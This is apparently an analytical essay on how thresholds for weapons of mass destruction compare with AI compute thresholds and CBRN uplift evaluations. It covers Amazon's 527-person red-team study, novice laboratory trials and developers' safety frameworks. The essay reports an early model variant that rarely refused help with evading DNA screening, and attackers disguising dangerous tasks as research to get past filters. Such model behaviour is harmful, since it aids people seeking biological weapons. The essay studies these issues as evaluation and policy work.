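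The IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium reflects its budget as well as physics. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would need about twice as many inspections. Moore calls the IAEA chronically underfunded and says any change would be politically charged.

A different weakness of the 20 per cent line is that crossing it triples the number of significant quantities in almost the same material. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent contains 197.5 kg of uranium-235, or 2.6 significant quantities. At 20 per cent it contains 200 kg, or eight significant quantities. Several companies are designing reactors that run on fuel just below the line.

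The IAEA's standard, "cannot be excluded", is close to the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. It suits the IAEA because meeting it leads only to an inspection.

### Range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement, begun in 1987, under which 35 countries restrict exports of missiles and drones. Its strictest rules cover those that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Members should almost always refuse to export these, and should never export the factories that make them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the founders took 500 kg to be the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km to be the shortest distance for a strategic strike. They based both figures on the needs of one particular weapon, so they did not have to decide how much destruction is too much.

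The Missile Technology Control Regime based its thresholds of 300 km range and 500 kg payload on nuclear weapons, and they fit other weapons badly. Members extended the regime to chemical and biological weapons in January 1993, but those weapons need lighter payloads, which many more missiles and drones can carry. Officials therefore have to judge what the buyer intends, which is harder to do consistently than reading a specification. Manufacturers can also design missiles to stay just under the limits. Russia and India advertised a range of 290 km for their BrahMos cruise missile, and extended the range after India joined the regime in 2016.

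Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime change its control list by consensus, but each government can reinterpret the limits because it decides for itself which exports to approve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States began asking other members in 2017 to relax the rules on drones. In 2020 it alone moved some large drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h into the less restricted category. Since September 2025 it has reviewed drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that this change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, and that the State Department wanted to make American companies more competitive.

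The change may do little harm, since two RAND reports had played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. But the limits of 300 km and 500 kg largely stopped affecting drones, even though the limits themselves stayed the same.

### Lists of chemicals and microbes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, that determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical. The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* weigh a chemical's danger against its peaceful uses.

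- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that could easily serve as weapons or their last ingredient, and that have little or no peaceful use. Sarin is one.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been weapons, or might be, but that industry may make in bulk. It includes phosgene, a gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

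The guidelines set no figure for toxicity, so the convention's members have to weigh each case. The annex states that the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but the OPCW could still find that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon at Kafr Zeita, because the convention's ban depends on the purpose for which a chemical is used.

The lists are slow to change. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the schedules stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020, although published accounts had alleged that Soviet scientists investigated nerve agents more toxic than those in Schedule 1. The treaty's members acted only after someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They agreed on an amendment in November 2019, which took effect seven months later.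 Using the poison was already illegal, but until the amendment took effect, the routine duties to declare Schedule 1 chemicals and open their production to inspectors didn't apply to it.

American law also uses a list for dangerous microbes and toxins, which it calls select agents. The law followed a case in 1995, when an alleged white supremacist obtained three vials of inactivated plague bacteria and prosecutors could charge him only with mail fraud. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* now requires the health secretary to list every agent that could pose "a severe threat to public health and safety". The secretary must consider:

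- the effect of exposure on human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines exist and how well they work;
- any other criterion the secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups.

A laboratory that holds a listed agent must register, and the government checks the people who handle it. The secretary must review the list at least every two years. Regulators removed five agents in January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

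The rules don't set a significant quantity for microbes, and the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) explains why. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and uranium, but pathogens are diverse, common in nature and able to multiply, so a count of vials may be meaningless within days. An earlier council committee had advised against such counts because they gave a false sense of security, and preferred to control who has access.

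The council called the select-agent rules "necessarily backward-looking" because regulators can list only what scientists have already found and studied. Restrictions can also slow research on a new disease, which is a good reason not to list the kind of agent that people know least about. Officials kept the virus that causes SARS off the list in 2004 for this reason.

### Grades for buildings and laboratories

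The US Energy Department grades its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from a release could reach, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2021), which oversees safety at the department's weapons sites. A Hazard Category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site. Harm from a Category 2 facility could spread within the site, and harm from a Category 3 facility would stay close to the source. Facilities that could cause less harm than this are below Category 3 and exempt from the department's main safety-analysis rules. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a hazard without regard to how likely an accident is.

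The department applies the grades by converting consequences into quantities of material. Staff first compare the amount of radioactive material in a building with a table of thresholds. They can then adjust the result for the material's form and location, since a solid block is harder to inhale than a powder. The lowest thresholds, as set in 1992, correspond to a dose of 10 rem to the whole body or 100 rem to a single organ. The whole-body dose is twice the annual limit for radiation workers used in the calculation.

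How this derivation went wrong is relevant to anyone writing an AI standard. The 1992 document mentioned the whole-body dose but not the organ dose, so officials who recalculated the thresholds from it years later left out the organs and raised the permitted amounts of many materials. The safety board also objected that the department accepted three versions of the standard at once. One version assumed that the lungs would absorb radioactive material in a less harmful way, which let a Category 3 building hold two to three times as much of some materials. For plutonium-239, the limit rose from about 68 curies (roughly 1.1 kg) to 162 curies (2.6 kg).

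Neither figure matches the IAEA's 8 kg or the Energy Department's own 4 kg for a bomb, because a threshold depends on the event it is meant to prevent. These two figures concern people breathing in plutonium, while the 8 kg and 4 kg figures concern someone building a weapon with it.

Biosafety levels grade laboratory work from 1 to 4. Level 1 is for well-understood microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for exotic microbes that carry a high risk of fatal disease, often with no vaccine or treatment. The level depends on how infectious a microbe is, how it spreads, how ill it makes people and what the laboratory does with it. The CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* sets out the levels used in the United States. It is advisory, although other rules and contracts can make it binding.

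Biosafety levels protect workers and neighbours from accidents, but they are a poor guide to what a thief could do with a microbe. The anthrax bacterium is among the microbes that security officials fear most, yet laboratories may handle it at level 2 or 3 because it rarely spreads between people and treatments exist. Many laboratories also assumed that a microbe's risk group alone determined the room's level, although the procedure and the skill of the staff matter too. The WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* relies instead on assessing the risk of the particular work. According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the manual replaces the old upper levels with "heightened control measures" and "maximum containment measures".

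### Compute thresholds in law

Each kind of rule has a rough equivalent for AI.

| What the rule measures | Existing rules | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of material | Significant quantities | Training compute |
| Performance | Missile range and payload | Score on a capability evaluation |
| Intrinsic hazard | Chemical schedules, select agents | List of dangerous abilities or types of model |
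| Consequences if containment fails | Nuclear hazard categories, biosafety levels | Graded level for a model and the way its developer runs it |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is the only one of the four equivalents for which lawmakers have set a number.

| Rule | Operations | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
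| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Duties of frontier developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $10^{26}$ | Duties of frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule on closed model weights (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Export licence | Abandoned May 2025 |

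The European threshold gives a provisional classification, like the first step in grading a nuclear facility. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. California's law allows neither correction. The American nuclear standard of 1992 let staff lower a facility's category in light of local conditions but included no instruction to raise it. The safety board warned that this could leave dangerous buildings in too low a category.

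### How well compute predicts danger

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from published figures, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's closed one in early 2025, grew out of a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about

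$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Further training to make R1 reason added comparatively little.

Specialised models in biology can also fall below the general thresholds. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and RNA sequence, which works out at about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The revoked executive order would have covered Evo 2, because the order's threshold for biology was a thousand times lower than its general one. Exceeding that threshold doesn't make the model dangerous, and its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. But a lawmaker worried about biological design would need a separate threshold for it.

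*The LLM Mirage* makes a general case against compute thresholds. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. Researchers in China built a dataset for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. These examples show that small models can be weapons, but they are weaker evidence about mass destruction, because recognising a ship's radar doesn't help anyone grow a pathogen. The paper also argues that compute thresholds are easy to bargain away because governments never specified what harm the limits were meant to prevent.

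Hendrycks and colleagues report a strong correlation between computation and test results, which is compatible with these examples but doesn't show the amount of computation at which a model becomes dangerous. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ now.

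Training compute also leaves out work done after training. The same model can score much higher if it computes for longer before answering, and it can gain abilities from software that lets it search, run code or call other models.

The threshold also covers harmless models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above $10^{25}$ operations, and few of their developers thought the models could give serious help with a biological weapon.

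Training compute is still useful for deciding whom to inspect. A company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a regulator can check the estimate against the company's chips and electricity bills. A significant quantity of nuclear material serves the same limited purpose. It would be a mistake to treat $10^{26}$ operations as the point at which a model becomes a weapon, or to treat every model below it as safe.

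### Scores, lists and grades

A test score measures dangerous capability more directly than an amount of computation does, just as a missile's range measures it more directly than the weight of its steel. But the missile limits were based on a physical quantity, the weight of an early warhead. A comparable threshold for AI would require evidence that people using models that score, say, 70 per cent on a laboratory test can complete a step in making a weapon that people using models that score 50 per cent can't. Without that evidence, the threshold would be arbitrary. Like missile designers, developers would also have an incentive to stay just below it.

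A list could name types of model, such as biological design tools, or particular abilities. If the chemical guidelines were applied to AI, a general-purpose chatbot could never meet the Schedule 1 condition of having little or no peaceful use. At most it would resemble a Schedule 3 chemical, which industry makes in bulk and inspectors monitor lightly. A narrow model trained only to design toxins would be a much better candidate for Schedule 1, the strictest list. The select-agent criteria consider whether treatments are available, and an AI list could likewise consider whether defenders have a patch or vaccine against the attacks a model helps with.

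Grades based on consequences would suit AI best in one respect, because they can cover both the model and the place that holds it. A company that runs a model on guarded servers and a company that publishes the weights could receive different grades for the same model. Anthropic modelled its internal safety levels on biosafety levels. An open-weight model has no containment, so an assessor would have to grade it as if containment had already failed.

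The Energy Department could convert kilograms of radioactive material into doses because physicists know how radioactive dust travels and what it does to the body. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for converting a model's abilities into expected injuries. Until someone does, experts would have to assign the grades by judgement, as they do for laboratories. They would also need separate grades for accidents and theft, because a model, like anthrax, might need only modest precautions against escape but be much more valuable to a thief than those precautions suggest.

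## Biological and other CBRN evaluations set against the criteria

In their safety frameworks, AI developers describe the abilities that worry them, then run tests to judge whether a model has them. Companies word these descriptions differently, which affects what a test has to show.

### How three developers define the danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars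 and recent PhDs that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI releases a High model only after sufficiently reducing the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. A model reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering work without a human. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

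Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is the only one of the three with thresholds that also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches Google's critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The April version added a lower, "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

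| Threshold | Who gets the help | Harm in question | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | Novices | A known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Mainly a highly dangerous new threat | Not stated |
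| Google tracked level | People with low to medium resources | Significant but not severe | A world without generative AI |
| Google critical level | People with low to medium resources | Severe | A world without generative AI |

When the baseline is a fixed past year, a new model can cross a threshold even if it is no better than last year's open-weight models. Crossing a threshold matters less to Google's release decision if other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, because Google then counts the added risk of its own release as low. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

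The companies also have very different amounts of harm in mind. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, which is 300,000 times California's figure of 50 dead or seriously injured. Anthropic acknowledges the gap and says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses California's definition in separate documents.

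### Models that have reached them

Anthropic treats its leading models as past CB-1 but short of CB-2. It made that judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 "with some uncertainty". For the earlier Mythos 5, it had called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as CB-1, but it considers the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

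OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating for the two models OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google reported in August 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an "alert threshold" for CBRN, which Google uses to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

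Companies respond to these verdicts mainly by restricting which users can ask which questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. A capability threshold classes both products the same way, although they differ greatly in how much help they give a member of the public.

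### Amazon's 527 red teams

In July 2026 Amazon published one of the largest trials so far of whether a model helps amateurs plan CBRN attacks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable "red teams", each made up of one person playing the attacker. The model was unreleased, and participants knew it only by a false name.

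Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological exercises needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The researchers argued that people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice and that specialists didn't need it. The nuclear exercise had no minimum coursework requirement, because an introductory physics course does little to prepare people for smuggling.

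Participants in the first three exercises played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event. This is the number that Jenkins used in 1978, although he counted deaths. Those in the nuclear exercise played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain enough material for one weapon and take it across a border. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

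- Group A planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine, then returned for a four-hour session to revise the plan with the model.
- Group B planned for one day with the search engine only.
- Group C used the model from the start and planned for one day.

The researchers measure generative uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from nothing, by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. They measure revisionist uplift, the model's help in improving a plan, by comparing Group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans. But Group A also had four more hours to think, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second comparison can't separate the model's contribution from that of the extra time.

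At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete. Operational experts, who had studied terrorism or worked in security, judged whether the attacker would avoid being caught at each step. Both groups estimated the plan's chances of delivering the weapon and of causing the intended casualties. If two scores differed widely, another expert joined the grading.

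The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total, but its conclusion gives 67. This is probably because 11 people were counted twice, as both radiological and nuclear experts, since according to the paper these two panels largely coincided. The group sizes also add up to 531 instead of 527. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the results.

### A gain of ten points

The researchers fixed their decision rule before collecting data. They would count a gain on a measure as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once and was at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

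They added three secondary tests. First, they checked whether experts rated at least 10% of cases as instruction at the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD. Second, they searched conversations for instructional and technical words, and found them in 96% or more of cases in every domain. This is a very weak test, since words like "steps" and "gram" also appear in recipes. Third, they compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of real plots.

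| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cases with expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Estimated chance of delivery | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Real plots that got that far | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | Not rated |
| Benchmark from real plots | 3% | 4% | 2% | None |

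In the nuclear exercise, "delivery" means obtaining and smuggling the material. The estimates are for plans written with the model's help, and in each case the table gives the lower of the two panels' averages.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. For that result, they report a significant gain for plans written from scratch but don't mention one for revised plans, although their rule requires both. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science. Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its filters, and a follow-up test found no measure above the thresholds. The table therefore covers the model before these changes, not the version that customers received.

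The finding of "no material uplift" in biology is useful evidence about the quality of participants' plans, but poor evidence about small changes in the chance of a disaster. Technical experts estimated that plans written from scratch with the model had, on average, a 7% chance of delivery and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. The 10-percentage-point gain that counted as material uplift was therefore impossible on either measure, even if participants without the model had scored zero. A rise in the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 2.6% would have more than doubled the danger without counting as material uplift. Scores for accuracy and completeness had more room to rise, so the test could still have detected a material gain there.

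Another problem is that the historical benchmarks are lowest where attackers have failed most often. A radiological plan had to beat only 7% for delivery because just 3 of 42 known plots led to the use of an agent. No radiological or biological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the one that injured 50 people and the four that injured at least 10. A lower bar makes some sense, because a plausible plan is a bigger change in a field where nobody has succeeded, but it means a model can pass the radiological test with a score that would fail the chemical one. The comparison also includes only plans made with the model, so it can't show how much of the result the model caused.

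The goals weren't equally hard either. The biological plan had to cause 100 serious infections, while the radiological one only had to expose 100 people to dangerous radiation. Experts thought the radiological plans had a 23% chance of delivery and a 21% chance of reaching their goal, so in their view a plan that was delivered would almost always succeed. The clearest uplift was thus in the radiological domain, where "mass casualties" required least. Egypt and Saudi Arabia disputed that domain's place in the mass-destruction category in 2023. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have recorded the radiological uplift as a crossed CBRN threshold, because their thresholds cover only chemistry and biology.

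### Plans that nobody carried out

The most basic objection to the study is that its 527 participants only wrote documents, and none of them bought chemicals or grew microbes. When an expert gives a plan a 23% chance of success, that figure is a guess that no later result can correct, because nobody will carry out the plan.

Gupta and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call it the most fundamental limitation. They reply that it is inherent in the subject, because researchers "cannot and must not" let anyone carry out such plans outside a controlled setting. They say the field therefore needs better substitutes that narrow the gap between an imagined attack and a feasible one.

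This fully defends the researchers' conduct but only partly defends their numbers, some more than others. The absolute estimates are shaky. Technical experts gave the biological plans a 7% chance of delivery, while operational experts reading the same documents gave them 25%. The technical experts also gave chemical plans an 11% chance of delivery and an 11% chance of mass casualties, as if every release would harm 100 people. In the historical data, 11 of 214 releases did. Many of those attackers may not have been trying to harm that many, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

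The difference between the groups' average scores is more trustworthy than the averages themselves, because an expert who is too generous to every plan raises both averages by about the same amount. The difference would still be inflated if the model made plans sound better than they were. Facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me", but they couldn't remove a fluent style, which an expert may mistake for competence.

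Researchers could check this safely by asking beginners to write plans for a harmless laboratory procedure, some with a model's help and some without. Experts would predict which plans would work, and the beginners would then try them. If the predictions were accurate, and equally so for both groups, the experts' ratings of weapons plans would deserve more confidence.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Participants spent weeks on harmless exercises that together resemble a virology workflow, some with language models and some with the internet alone. The preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed the core of the workflow.

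Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, well within the range of chance. The results for individual tasks looked better for the models. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, which just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the data were compatible with anything from a decrease of a quarter to an increase by a factor of more than 2.6.

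When fewer than 7% of people succeed unaided, a trial of this size has a good chance of detecting a change only if the model raises the rate to about 22%. Reliably detecting a doubling would take more than 300 people in each group. The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. It is weak evidence on whether they doubled the small number of beginners who succeed, which matters more to a government worried about a few dangerous people.

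A much smaller laboratory pilot, *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (2025), had five people with AI and five without. Gupta and colleagues, who compared past trials, report that its results tend to favour the AI group but are too few to be conclusive. They also list an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic, which found no evidence of uplift.

The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems of this kind. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices may have been holding the models back.

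| Trial | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Questions on biological threats | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Planning, with Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times the score |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory work | Leaned towards AI, too few people |
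| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | No significant difference in completion |
| On-screen biology, 2026 | 57 | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Amazon, 2026 | 527 | Planning CBRN attacks | Material uplift in one domain of four |

These results are compatible. A beginner can copy a model's answers onto a written test, but needs practiced skill to follow its advice in a laboratory. The trials also used different models, and those from 2024 and 2026 differ greatly. The one large laboratory trial tested models that were well over a year old by the end of 2026. Repeating it with current models would do more to settle the question of novice uplift than another set of exam questions.

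### From helping beginners to replacing experts

The leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI have passed the thresholds for helping beginners, but neither company has settled whether a model can do the work of an expert. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one set of biological tests for the High threshold and another for the Critical threshold. Testing beginners in a laboratory does little to show whether a model meets the Critical threshold, so several of the newer tests don't involve them.

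*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three exploratory evaluations. In the first, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model couldn't have read the answers. In the second, the model invents new computational methods for biology, and OpenAI scores their accuracy and novelty separately. In the third, the firm Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow involving three harmless organisms the model can do alone.

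All three resemble research more than a multiple-choice exam does, but they are still far from what the thresholds describe. A model that predicts 21 experiments well might save a weapons scientist time, but the score doesn't show whether the scientist could then work without a colleague. Neither the prediction nor the simulation shows what happens when a real culture dies.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's public evidence, criticizes the CB-2 verdict for depending heavily on evaluations that people have to run. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, more than three months before the verdict. Evaluations with human experts are usually better evidence, but they are slow and costly, so a company that releases a stronger model every two months can't easily repeat them for each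 release.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how little time outside evaluators have to test a model before release. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

Its more important finding was that an early variant, tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered only if someone had got past the filters. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, but a refusal rate measures a model's willingness to help rather than its ability.

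### People who tried

All the trials described so far used recruited participants as attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic published evidence about attempts by real users, which no trial can supply. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no other developer had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for this purpose.

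Developers' reports on their own monitoring come closest to showing how many people attempt such attacks, but they give a poor count because each company sees only its own users. Some of the suspicious users counted as "potential" cases may also have innocent reasons. A rise in reported cases could mean that more people are trying or that the company has become better at noticing them.

One company's account shows that the concern isn't purely hypothetical, but it gives little evidence of the problem's scale. If several developers published such reports using common definitions, and included how many conversations they had searched and how many suspicious users turned out to be legitimate, governments could at least follow a trend.

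### What the tests cover and what they miss

The measures fall very unevenly across scale, irreversibility, attribution and accessibility.

| Criterion | Closest measure in use | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Experts' estimate that a plan would reach 100 casualties | How many people an attack would harm beyond 100 |
| Irreversibility | Tests of one model with and without its safeguards | Whether the harm would spread or last |
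| Attribution | Experts' estimate that police would stop the plot | Whether investigators could find the attacker afterwards |
| Accessibility | Novices' results with and without a model | Whether more people would try |

The tests cover accessibility better than any other criterion. Amazon's trial specifies what its attackers know and how much money they have, and the laboratory trials show what hands-on work beginners can do. But Amazon's trial fixes the budget at $7,500, so it can't show whether a model makes an attack cheaper. Its comparison groups also had only a search engine, not an open-weight model.

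Amazon's casualty estimates appear to measure scale, but the researchers chose the target in advance. A plan likely to harm 100 people and one likely to harm 100,000 could get the same mark. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has the clearest statement of severity, referring to harm on the scale of COVID-19, but the tests relevant to it measure skill at research tasks. Experts have to judge whether that skill could lead to millions of deaths. A test would most need to address scale, which the 1948 definition covers with the phrase "comparable in destructive effect".

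No trial scores irreversibility. The microbe in Amazon's biological scenario doesn't normally pass from person to person, so even a perfect plan would have provided no evidence about uncontrolled spread, the danger Nixon gave as his reason for renouncing germ weapons. The nearest substitute is SecureBio's practice of testing the same model with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards give some idea of the capabilities the public would permanently have if someone stole the model's weights and posted them online.

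Google considers whether society could recover. It argues that a leaked model would be especially damaging for CBRN because some defences are so hard to build, whereas automated defence could limit the harm from a model that is good at cyber attack. It still recommends the same level of security for both. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is less concerned about models that stay on a company's servers, on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. That is plausible for crude attacks, but it fails if the first serious misuse is the release of a contagious pathogen, or if nobody notices that a model was involved.

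Of the four criteria, attribution gets the least attention. Amazon's operational experts estimated how likely security forces were to stop each plot before the attack. The study left out the attacker's escape and any message sent afterwards, which would provide most of the evidence about attribution. SecureBio's questions on evading screening are slightly more relevant, because an order that a DNA supplier has screened also leaves a record. But they mainly test whether someone could obtain a forbidden item, and the published result is how often the model refused.

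## Cyber evaluations set against the criteria

Biological weapons have been on the list of weapons of mass destruction since 1948, so a biology test only has to measure how much a model helps someone make one. Cyber weapons are not listed, so before a cyber test can count towards a mass-destruction class, someone has to show that cyber attacks could do harm comparable to that of the listed weapons.

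### Five premises against the label

The National Defense University argued in 2021 that cyber weapons are not weapons of mass destruction. Its case rests on five premises:

- *Unproven lethality.* No cyber attack has killed people in large numbers.
- *Indirect harm.* Code makes a computer misbehave, the computer stops a pump or a ventilator, and only then does anyone get hurt. The harm comes at a second or third remove.
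- *No legal consensus.* States don't agree that cyber weapons form a special class.
- *Everyday use.* Spies, soldiers and criminals use cyber tools all the time, while the use of a listed weapon is a rare and shocking event.
- *No physical form.* Inspectors can't count, seize or destroy code as they can warheads and drums of chemicals.

Lethality and indirectness bear on destructive effect, the criterion in the 1948 clause on future weapons. The lack of consensus is a weaker reason, because no one can agree on a new class before someone proposes it. Everyday use and the lack of physical form are mainly reasons to expect that controls would fail.

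Two of the university's researchers, John Caves and Seth Carus, had already considered the question in 2014, after collecting definitions of WMD. They found no advantage for the United States in classing cyber weapons as WMD. They worried that the label would lead to a treaty restricting these weapons before the Pentagon had worked out how to use them. Two years later, American forces were using cyber weapons against Islamic State. This fits the wider record, in which states give up weapons they don't need.

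### A class for the worst cyber weapons

In 2017 an American air force officer at the Air War College proposed a compromise in which only cyber weapons designed to cause mass casualties or mass destruction would count as WMD, and armed forces could keep the rest. The officer took three conditions for a WMD from the specialist Al Mauroni: it must be designed as a weapon, it must be able to kill or injure more than 1,000 people at one time and place, and international conventions must treat it as special.

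The officer cited Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2009, as evidence that people design code as a weapon. To show that such weapons could cause casualties, the officer used three examples from the Pentagon's law of war manual, which were causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a town, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. No convention treated cyber weapons as special, but the officer argued that discussions at the UN met the spirit of that condition.

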